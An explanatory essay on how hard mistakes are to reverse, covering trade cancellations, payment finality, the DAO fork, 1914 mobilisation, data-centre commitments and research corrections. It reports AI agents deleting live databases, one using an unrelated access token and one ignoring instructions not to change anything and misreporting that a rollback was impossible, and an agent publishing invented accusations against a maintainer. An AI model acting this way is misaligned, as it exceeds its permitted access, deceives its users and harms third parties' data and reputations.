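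Traders at Themis Trading contrasted Goldman's treatment with Knight's, whose trades had to stand. The prices explain the difference more simply than favouritism does, though favouritism is possible. Goldman had offered options at $1 regardless of their value, so many of the trades were far from the market price. Knight had traded enormous quantities, mostly near the current price. The cancellation rules applied to each trade separately, and a typical Knight trade didn't reveal the mistake that was obvious from the total.

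The best argument for firm rules is that other people have already acted on the trades. Someone who bought from Knight may have sold the shares on, or sold something else to limit the risk. Cancelling 4 million trades would have disrupted an unknown number of these later ones. A second argument is that a firm that expects a rescue has less reason to guard against errors like the one on Knight's eighth server. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said "there was not a good reason to socialize the losses" (quoted in Financial Planning, *Schapiro: No "Concrete Plan" to Alter Erroneous Trade Rules*).

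But there is also a case for cancelling trades. Much of Knight's loss went to other traders as a windfall. Cancelling a trade returns that money to the firm that lost it, and a counterparty who hasn't yet relied on the trade loses only an unexpected gain. A rigid rule against cancelling can also destroy a firm over one technician's mistake, and Knight was large enough for its failure to hurt its customers and the market.

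Adjusting prices, as the options exchanges did for some of Goldman's trades, is a sensible compromise. The counterparty keeps the contract, along with any trades that depend on it, but pays something closer to a fair price. This works when a fair price is easy to find. For Knight, officials would have had to estimate what 154 share prices would have been, moment by moment, without Knight's orders. So there was a strong case for letting its trades stand, even though the result was harsh.

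### Finality in payment systems

Payment systems involve the same choice between protecting the payer and protecting those who rely on the payment. Finality is the point after which a system's rules let no one revoke a transfer.

If completed payments could be reversed when a bank fails, the failure could spread to other banks. Suppose Bank A pays Bank B $80 million, B uses the money to pay Bank C, and then A collapses. If the system reverses A's payment, B may be unable to cover its payment to C. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 prevents this by protecting transfers in designated systems from being reversed when a participant becomes insolvent.

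Ordinary payments vary widely in how long a payer has to correct a mistake:

| Payment | Who can take the money back | When the chance usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The cardholder's bank, through a "chargeback" against the merchant | Often after 120 days |
| American batch transfer (ACH) | The sender's bank, for errors such as a duplicate or a wrong amount | Five banking days after settlement |
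| American wire transfer (Fedwire) | Nobody, without the receiving side's consent or a court order | When the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank |
| Instant transfer (FedNow, SEPA Instant) | Nobody, without the receiving side's consent or a court order | Within seconds |
| Blockchain | Nobody, unless the network's users agree to change its record | About 13 minutes on Ethereum, or an hour by convention on Bitcoin |

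These limits don't guarantee success. A batch reversal can fail because the recipient has emptied the account, and a merchant can contest a chargeback.

Finality also doesn't settle who is entitled to the money. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but wired them nearly $900 million. Some lenders returned the money, while others kept about $500 million. A federal judge ruled in 2021 that those lenders could keep it, and an appeals court overturned that decision in 2022. The wires were final throughout. Citibank was seeking a new payment in the opposite direction, and needed two years of litigation to win the legal argument.

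Another approach is to let the transfer stand and make somebody else compensate the payer. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending an instant payment to a fraudster, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The scheme doesn't cover a payer who types the wrong account number. Because instant payments leave almost no time for correction, protection has to come from checks before the payment or compensation after it.

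### The DAO theft and Ethereum's fork

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, with no central operator to ask for a refund. Users can reverse an accepted transaction only if enough of them adopt a different record, as Ethereum's users did in 2016.

The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. It had raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. The program paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the investor's balance, so an investor could request another withdrawal during each payout. On 17 June 2016 an attacker did this and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from spending the money for about four weeks.

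That delay made a reversal feasible, because the ether stayed in a known place and no innocent buyer had received it. Developers proposed a "hard fork", a change to the software that would move the DAO's ether, including the stolen part, into a new program from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% of the vote supported the change, but holders of most of the ether did not vote. The fork took place on 20 July and left other people's transactions in place, so it was closer to a targeted correction than a rollback of the whole record.

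Some users refused to adopt it and kept running the old software, arguing that a record that a majority can edit offers no real finality. Their version became Ethereum Classic, a separate network with its own currency, where the attacker kept the ether. After the split, a payment signed for one network was at first often valid on the other, so anyone could copy it across, and some exchanges lost coins this way.

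The fork recovered the investors' money on one network but caused a permanent split. It also did not guarantee that later users would be rescued too. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many digital wallets depended on, freezing about 514,000 ether. Ethereum's users never agreed on a fork to release it.

### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

In late 2026, the law was still unsettled on who pays when someone asks an AI agent to buy one printer cartridge and it buys 60. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?*, calls the legal protections "murky".

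American law caps a cardholder's liability at $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who gave an agent a card and told it to shop will struggle to show that the agent had no such authority. Similarly, the rules for debit cards and bank transfers don't count most transfers as unauthorised if they were made by a person the customer gave access to. Both sets of rules refer to a "person", and it isn't clear how they apply to software.

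The user has a good claim if the merchant was at fault, for example by delivering the wrong goods. American state laws on electronic transactions also let an individual undo some mistakes made when dealing with a seller's automated system, if that system offered no chance to correct them. This protects a person who types 60 instead of 1, but doesn't clearly protect someone whose agent makes the same mistake. The same laws also allow software to form a binding contract that no human has reviewed.

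European and British consumers are better placed, because they can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, whether the buyer or the agent made the mistake. The exceptions include perishable food and hotel rooms for fixed dates, both of which an agent could plausibly get wrong.

Companies have also published technical rules for agents' payments, mostly to establish what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates". One type records the user's instructions, such as a maximum price, and another records the exact basket the user approved. A user charged for 60 printer cartridges has strong evidence against the merchant if the approved basket held one, but the evidence favours the merchant if the user's instructions allowed up to $2,000 of printer supplies. A mandate can help decide a dispute,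 but any refund still has to come from the merchant, the card system or the company that runs the agent.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released the same month, limits losses in advance. Its payment tokens work only with one merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time, and the merchant remains responsible for returns. x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, lets software pay for web services, typically in stablecoins, digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar. These payments have no chargebacks, so the buyer gets a refund only if the seller sends the money back. Low spending limits therefore matter more with x402, especially if an agent makes thousands of small payments before anyone checks.

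Mistakes can also happen when both sides use software. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine, an exchange in Singapore, caused customers' accounts to buy the cryptocurrency ether from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, and Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract, under which completed orders were irreversible.

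Quoine had argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. Because no human had agreed to the individual trades, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed when writing the software and up to the time of the trades. It found that the programmer had not set the extreme price to exploit such a mistake. That test suits a program that follows fixed instructions, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent that chooses its own price, because the agent's developer may never have considered the situation and its user may not know about the trade.

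## What can be recovered after agents delete data, build or mobilise?

An equal payment in the other direction would correct a mistaken payment, even if nobody can force the recipient to make it, but no equally simple action would undo deleting a database, mobilising an army or half-building a data centre.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a test version of the system, it ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

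The agent needed an access token to carry out the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also be used to delete live data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. Railway warns customers of this in its documentation and recommends keeping separate copies.

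The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it and got the software running again, but three months of reservations and new customers were missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the database, and Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix.

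Railway recovered the data on Sunday. It had kept "disaster backups" at another site in case of fires and hardware failures. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and says that PocketOS got all its data back.

Crane posted a public message to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later still had no answer on whether recovery was possible. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper connecting with Crane, so most of the delay was not technical.

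Eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, a Railway employee told another customer, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletion by the same route was immediate and permanent. Railway kept disaster backups, so "permanent" may have meant that it did not promise to restore deleted data, rather than that it could not. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, which may have helped PocketOS recover its data. Recovery can depend on reaching someone who holds a copy and is willing to search for it.

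### Replit, and what decides recovery

Jason Lemkin restored his database without outside help in July 2025, after Replit's agent had wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr, the company affected, says the agent had deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Replit used a single database for both testing and live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration containing real data and that Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work.

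Having several copies of data is little protection if one command can delete them all. In February 2026, an AI agent ran a command that destroyed the database of Alexey Grigorev's online course platform, including two and a half years of students' work, and every automatic backup he could see. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that the command had not reached and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, as Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. An agent also deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor, but Dropbox had a separate, usable copy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

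Copies also expire. Replit offers seven days of history for live databases on its Core plan (*Data recovery*). As with checkpoints, this helps only if somebody notices the mistake within that time. After the PocketOS incident, Railway introduced a 48-hour wait before deletions of this kind take effect (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). That is ample time to notice that a whole database has gone, but it may not be enough to notice a missing table that staff consult once a month.

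Restoring a backup doesn't recover the work people and agents have done since it was made. If a rental platform takes 200 bookings a day, a day-old backup is missing 200 bookings and a 90-day-old one is missing 18,000. If agents triple the number of changes a company makes each day, they also triple what it can lose between nightly backups, so a backup schedule designed for human staff may be too infrequent for a large group of agents.

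Sometimes only the raw material survives. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the whole edited second series of a reality show in 2026. Early reports blamed an AI agent, but TV4 attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The original footage survived, so nobody had to film the show again, but editors had to recut the series, and TV4 postponed the launch from November to 2027.

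### July 1914

Standing down an army, unlike restoring a database, often requires a rival to cooperate. Mobilisation meant calling up reservists, collecting horses and supplies, and moving everything towards a frontier by train. On its own, it was expensive but reversible. During the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, Russia and Austria-Hungary kept extra troops under arms for months and then stood them down. But in the summer of 1914, several states mobilised in response to one another within days.

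| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary, with part of its army mobilising, declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Tsar Nicholas II approves Russian general mobilisation, then cancels it that evening and allows only a partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary |
| 30 July | The Tsar orders general mobilisation after all |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilisation, and Germany demands that Russia stop |
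| 1 August | France and Germany order general mobilisation, and Germany declares war on Russia |

Each order made it more dangerous for the other states to hold back. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia, with its longer distances and sparser railways, was still assembling its army. Once Russia began mobilising, Germany lost part of that time each day it waited. The Russian generals opposed a partial mobilisation because it would disrupt a general one if they needed it later. General Joffre told French ministers on 31 July that each day of delay would mean giving up 15 to 20 kilometres of territory.

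The economist Thomas Schelling described this mechanism in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a chapter on "the dynamics of mutual alarm". When moving first brings a large advantage, a government that doesn't want war may still prepare to fight because it fears its neighbour is about to attack. The neighbour sees the preparations and has the same reason to hurry.

Suppose a state loses 30 if it fails to mobilise when its neighbour is about to attack, and 10 if it mobilises when no attack is coming. If *p* is the probability of an attack, mobilising is better when 30*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 25%. One state's mobilisation can push its neighbour's estimate of *p* above that threshold, and the neighbour's response then seems to confirm the first state's fears. If better defences reduced the loss from mobilising too late to 10, the threshold would rise to 50%. Schelling therefore wanted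 armed forces that could safely wait.

On 1 August the German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. A telegram from his ambassador in London had suggested that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral too, if Germany didn't attack France. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him this was impossible. By his account, Moltke said that the deployment of an army of millions had taken a year to plan and couldn't be improvised, and that the Kaiser would end up with a disorganised crowd of armed men without supplies. Later that evening it became clear that the British offer had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser let the western plan go ahead.

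Moltke probably overstated the difficulty. Barbara Tuchman recounts in *The Guns of August* (1962) that General von Staab, who had run the General Staff's railway division, was offended by the implication that his staff couldn't have moved the armies east. After the war he published a book arguing that they could have moved four of Germany's seven armies there by 15 August. But nobody ever carried out his plan, so it wasn't tested in a crisis.

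Austria-Hungary did redirect an army, but this took weeks, and the war plans depended on saving days. Its Second Army was on its way to the Serbian front when the high command decided that it needed the troops against Russia. The railway staff advised against turning the trains round, so the army completed its journey south and began leaving for the Russian front only around 18 August. Much of it missed the opening battles there.

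The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", and he developed the argument in *War by Timetable* (1969). He argued that each government expected its preparations to deter the others, and that the detailed plans then left them no chance to reconsider. This fits Germany best, because its plan required troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, before the main army had assembled. For Germany, mobilisation therefore led almost directly to war. The other powers could have mobilised and waited behind their frontiers.

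Marc Trachtenberg argues in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that leaders understood what general mobilisation would mean and did not lose control. On 29 July the German ambassador warned Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, that further Russian measures would force Germany to mobilise and that a European war would then be hard to prevent. Sazonov pressed for general mobilisation the next day because he thought war was already unavoidable. The Tsar had cancelled general mobilisation on 29 July, which also shows that a ruler could still overrule the generals.

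Trachtenberg's case is convincing for Russia, and it weakens any claim that the timetables alone caused the war. But leaders who understand a choice can still find that other people's choices have made one option much worse. Sazonov believed war was unavoidable partly because of what Austria-Hungary and Germany had already done. Some leaders also lacked important facts. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, apparently learned of the plan to seize Liège only on 31 July. Leaders still made the decisions, but the timetables left them less time and made waiting riskier.

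### Why buildings and machines are hard to resell

Construction moves more slowly than mobilisation, and cancelling a project rarely exposes anyone to attack. But much of what a company builds may be worth little to anyone else.

Economists call an asset specialised if it is worth much more in its present use than in any other. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press that one publisher rents for $5,500 a day, while the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The owner would lose $2,000 a day if the first publisher left, so the publisher can threaten to leave unless the rent falls. Owners of specialised assets therefore want long contracts before they build.

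Losses on resale can be very large. Ramey and Shapiro, in *Displaced Capital* (2001), followed equipment from American aerospace plants that closed in the 1990s. On average it sold for about 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, even after they allowed for its age. More specialised equipment sold at a larger discount.

Prices fall further when many owners sell at once. As Shleifer and Vishny pointed out in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992), the buyers who would pay most for a specialised asset are usually other firms in the same industry, and a slump hits them at the same time. An airline can sell a spare aircraft for a good price in a normal year, but not when every other airline is also short of cash. An estimate of resale value based on one firm withdrawing alone is therefore too high when the whole industry withdraws together.

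### How contracts pass a commitment on

A long contract protects the owner of a specialised asset, but other firms can also come to rely on it. Suppose an AI company agrees to rent a data centre for 15 years at $100 million a year. The developer shows the lease to a bank and borrows $800 million to build the data centre, then orders transformers from a manufacturer, which borrows to expand its factory.

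If the AI company changes its mind before signing the lease, it loses little more than legal fees. A year later it owes $1.5 billion in rent, and the developer, the bank and the manufacturer have all made plans that depend on the lease. Reletting the building would recover part of this. If another tenant pays $70 million a year, the loss is $30 million a year, or $450 million over the whole lease. If nobody else wants the building, the contracts determine who bears the full loss.

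Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. They would equal fewer years if revenue keeps growing, and it was $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

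The $895 billion is not a reversal cost. Anthropic would receive computing in return for most of the money, and withdrawing would cost only what it couldn't cancel, use or pass on to somebody else. That varies with the type of commitment:

| Commitment | Can the buyer cancel it? | Can the buyer resell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent for a lease | Usually, at little cost | Seldom necessary |
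| Chips on order | Sometimes, with the loss of a deposit; other contracts require full payment | Easily while chips are scarce |
| Installed chips | No | Yes, but newer chips reduce their price |
| Long lease, or a minimum purchase of computing | Rarely, without paying much of the balance | Sometimes, if the landlord or supplier agrees |
| Site with a power connection | The owner can stop building, but must settle with contractors | Readily to another data centre company, for much less to anyone else |

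Withdrawing from a commitment can be cheap while demand is strong. In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some data-centre leases and let preliminary agreements lapse. They later said that Google and Meta had taken up some of the capacity. Microsoft could withdraw because other companies wanted the capacity, but that demand would be missing if all three wanted to withdraw at once.

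The financing makes losses more likely to spread after a joint withdrawal. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread to others. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and bondholders expect repayment whether or not anyone uses the data centres.

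In a "circular" deal, money returns to the firms that supplied it. In November 2025, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. If Anthropic could no longer pay, Microsoft would lose a customer and its investment would lose value. Such deals can make sense, since a supplier may know more than a bank about whether a customer will succeed. But if the customer runs into trouble, the supplier is a poor source of rescue money because it is losing money for the same reason.

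### How the cost rises in each case

Deleting data does most of its harm at once. Crane noticed the loss almost immediately, but that didn't save any data. The harm then grew more slowly as rental firms worked without their records, and it could have jumped again if the last copy had expired. Delaying a deletion before it takes effect helps far more than responding quickly afterwards.

In 1914, mobilisation became harder to reverse with each stage, and most stages involved a formal order. Leaders could reconsider between stages, as the Tsar did for less than a day. But each order in one capital could push other governments to their next stage, so a pause by one government was of limited use unless its rivals paused too.

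Construction costs rise more steadily as contractors do more work and buyers receive more equipment, but they jump when companies sign long contracts. If a project that nobody else wants spends $2 million a day, cancelling it a week late wastes $14 million. Regular reviews can limit that loss if managers are willing to act on bad news, but withdrawing is cheapest before companies sign the contracts that let others start borrowing and building.

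## Can a published statement or a damaged reputation be repaired?

A publisher can delete a false statement in seconds, but people who have read it will still remember it, other sites may have copied it, and researchers may have built on it. Once outsiders have seen the statement, the publisher can't fully undo its release and can only compensate, usually with a correction. The correction's effect depends on how many of the original readers see it and how much of the false belief it removes.

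### How much belief does a correction remove?

Psychologists call the lasting effect of a corrected claim the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert demonstrated it in 1994 with a fictional news report about a warehouse fire. One message implied that carelessly stored gas cylinders and oil paint had caused the fire. Some participants later read that the warehouse had contained neither. Even those who remembered this correction went on using the gas and paint to explain the fire.

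Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated one of these experiments online with 78 Americans. Everyone read 15 messages about a fire, the sixth of which gave a false cause. The thirteenth message corrected it for 46 participants, and 25 of those then read that the fire was arson. The other 32 received no correction. The researchers counted how often people blamed the gas or paint in their answers to six questions. Both corrected groups blamed them significantly less often than the uncorrected group.

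Everyone in that experiment read the false claim, so the results show that corrections helped but not how much of the claim's effect remained. Studies that include a group that never read the claim usually find that corrected readers still mention the false cause more often than that group does.

Estimates of how much a false claim still influences people after a correction vary widely. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 6,878 people. False claims shifted beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, corrections shifted them back by 1.14 to 1.33, and 0.75 to 1.06 remained. The figures come from different comparisons and don't add up exactly, but they suggest that a correction removes roughly half to two-thirds of the effect. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies and found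 a much smaller remaining effect, a correlation of 0.05 between having read a corrected claim and still being influenced by it.

Averages of how well corrections work can mislead. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined the belief that corrections removed, counted as positive, with the belief that was left, counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Counting the five pounds lost as positive and the five not lost as negative gives an average of zero, as if the diet had done nothing. Simmons separated the two measures and found that corrections had reduced belief by 0.48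 standard deviations and left 0.39.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended combining the measures but estimated the effect of corrections alone at 0.39. An effect of that size means that the average corrected reader believes the false claim less strongly than about 65% of uncorrected readers. They also found signs that researchers avoid publishing studies in which corrections fail, so even 0.39 may be too high. Simmons advises against quoting any of these averages because the studies behind them differ so much. It is safer to conclude only that corrections reduce belief in a false claim but usually don't eliminate it.

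Corrections also seem to work less well outside the laboratory. In *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) found a correlation of 0.48 between receiving a correction and believing the claim less when researchers had invented the claim. The correlation was only 0.14 for claims already circulating in the real world. People in an experiment have usually only just heard the claim and have no stake in it, and the experimenter makes sure they see the correction.

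A retraction may sometimes repair the damage a false accusation does to a person's reputation. In one experiment in *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), a negative claim about a person raised scores for how much readers relied on the claim by 3.74 points compared with a neutral story. When the researchers retracted the claim, the difference fell to 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the study as a whole found mixed evidence, and because the person was a stranger in a story, the experiment did not test whether a retraction would persuade an accused person's employer or neighbours.

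### Retracted research

Scientific journals can formally retract a paper, but other researchers often go on citing it. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the retraction appeared, and a passing citation doesn't always mean that an argument depends on the paper. But authors cited the papers in much the same way before and after retraction, which suggests that many of them didn't know about the retractions.

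Retraction is also slow. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) examined 2,047 retracted articles and found an average delay of 33 months between publication and retraction. The delay was about 50 months for articles published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. These figures overstate the improvement, because an article published in 2010 could not yet have taken ten years to retract.

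Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were reading new results closely, retractions came much sooner. Science Chronicle (2025) reports a median of 29 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and 139 days for journal articles. But a lot of work can come to depend on a paper within months. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that other papers had cited a May 2025 study claiming that ChatGPT improves students' learning hundreds of times when the publisher retracted it.

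AI systems can also pass on retracted findings. Researchers asked ChatGPT, using the older GPT-4o model, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A user who reads an answer without a warning and doesn't open the paper has no reason to suspect a problem.

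### OpenAI's withdrawal after one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript.

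This was a small commitment cascade, with one mistake and two dependent papers, and it was easy to correct for several reasons. OpenAI controlled the repository and didn't need a journal's permission. The known dependent papers were its own, so it could withdraw all three together. Outsiders had only a day to build on them. A sign error is also easier to settle than a charge of bad data or fraud, because anyone who can follow the argument can check it, and nobody has to investigate the author's conduct.

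The same error could have taken much more work to correct if it had gone unnoticed for longer. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) mentions a mathematician who withdrew a preprint 24 years after submitting it. Anyone correcting a result that old may have to check decades of papers by people they have never met. OpenAI's quick withdrawal is weak evidence of how many errors remain in the other 719 manuscripts, since the errors found within a day are likely to be the easiest to spot.

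### Public promises and the cost of retreat

Withdrawing three of 722 manuscripts was only mildly embarrassing, but a speaker who retreats from a firm public promise can lose much more. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support among citizens who think the leader has damaged the country's honour or credibility. Fearon called this loss of support "audience costs".

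Suppose a government would lose 10 by conceding in a dispute and 25 by fighting, so it would rather concede. If it publicly threatens war, and would lose another 20 in public support by breaking that threat, it would now lose 30 by conceding and would rather fight. A rival that understands this has a reason to give way, which is the purpose of the threat. But if the rival has made a similar threat, both governments now prefer war to conceding, though neither did at the start. In Fearon's model, these losses of support, called audience costs, grow as a crisis continues, and after a certain point neither side will back down.

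The heavy penalty for going back on a public promise is partly deliberate, because people have little reason to rely on a promise that the speaker can break without consequence. The penalty also makes a public promise dangerous when the speaker might be wrong.

In a survey experiment reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Michael Tomz (2007) asked American adults about a hypothetical president's response to one country's invasion of another. Some read that the president had stayed out, and others that the president had threatened to use force and then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. But in another survey experiment, reported in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that the penalty was much smaller if the president explained that new information had changed the decision.

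Historians and other political scientists doubt that audience costs matter much in real crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argue that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of, and that citizens care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said before. Marc Trachtenberg reviewed about a dozen crises between great powers in *Audience Costs* (2012) and found little evidence that audience costs were decisive in any of them.

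The historical evidence may understate audience costs. If leaders avoid making threats that they might have to abandon, few will be punished for abandoning one, even if the punishment would be severe. The surveys describe a clear threat and a clear retreat, both of which politicians work hard to avoid, so audience costs probably exist but are smaller in practice than in the surveys. A speaker can reduce them by stating in advance what would justify a change of mind.

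### An AI agent's attack on a programmer

A published statement can also damage the reputation of someone who didn't make it. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who understands any new code, and it had reserved this task for beginners. The agent's account then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent had researched him online and presented invented details as fact.

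Nobody has proved that the agent acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* pointed out that a human could have been posing as an AI. An anonymous person later came forward as the agent's operator and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. The agent's account had been active for 59 hours without a long break, which supports the view that the agent wrote the post without direction.

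The account soon published an apology but left the attack online. The operator said they responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional", and they kept it running for six more days. Because the operator was anonymous, Shambaugh could not demand a correction from anyone. He spent hours the same day writing a rebuttal, which he later judged had worked "for now". He also asked GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, not to delete it, because he wanted a public record of what had happened.

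The rebuttal didn't reach everyone who read the attack. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in places that linked directly to the agent's post. His count was informal, and people who agreed with the agent may have been more likely to link to its post. But the pattern fits the simpler explanation that many readers saw only one side.

The news site Ars Technica then published a second false statement. Its 13 February article about the attack contained quotations Shambaugh had never written. The site removed the article the same day, and two days later it admitted in an *Editor’s Note* (2026) that an AI tool had invented the quotations. It also fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

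This correction was quick, public and came from the original source, but some readers took the retraction to mean that the attack itself never happened. Shambaugh therefore asked the site to restore the text and mark exactly what was wrong. Removing a whole article can discard true information along with the false.

A chatbot can damage a reputation without publishing anything. ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who had asked about himself, that he had murdered two of his sons. By the time he filed a complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer. But he couldn't find out whether other users had received it, so he had no way to send them a correction.

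### What makes a correction work better

When a correction comes quickly, fewer people have read or relied on the false claim, and those who have are easier to persuade. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well after a delay or when people had encountered the claim several times. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, which is a reason to press a publisher for one even after somebody else has rebutted the story.

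Reaching the people who saw a false claim can matter more than improving the correction itself. Suppose 100,000 people believe the claim, 20,000 of them see the correction, and it persuades half of those, changing 10,000 minds. A better correction that persuaded three-quarters would change 15,000, but showing the original correction to twice as many people would change 20,000. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) found in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* that a correction's format made little difference. A publisher that knows who received a claim, such as a newsletter with a mailing list, can send the correction to the same people, but no such list exists for a post that strangers have copied.

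A correction should also explain what really happened. If readers learn only that the warehouse held no gas cylinders, they have no other cause for the fire, so gas remains the most convenient explanation. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites research in which corrections with an alternative explanation worked better than bare retractions. But when Connor Desai and Reimers told participants that the fire was arson, they found no clear benefit over a correction alone, though their groups were too small to rule out a benefit.

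Retracting a claim quickly can conflict with explaining what was wrong, because a publisher may know that the claim is false days before anyone knows the truth. The publisher can withdraw the claim at once and explain later, but the explanation must reach the same readers as the withdrawal. OpenAI avoided this problem because the sign error was both evidence that the argument failed and the reason it failed.

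## Why do agents follow one another into a choice that is hard to leave?

A traveller in a strange town may pick the fuller of two restaurants because the people inside seem to know which is better. The same traveller installs a messaging app because friends already use it. Other people's choices are evidence of the restaurant's quality, but they make the app itself more useful. If the traveller learned that everyone else had chosen by tossing a coin, the fuller restaurant would lose its appeal, while the app would be just as useful because friends would still be using it.

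Why agents copy others affects how hard a mistake is to reverse. Agents who copied others for information will leave when they get better information. But if they copied because they benefit from making the same choice as others, they may all know that they have the worse option and still stay, because each would be worse off as the only one to leave.

### Copying for information

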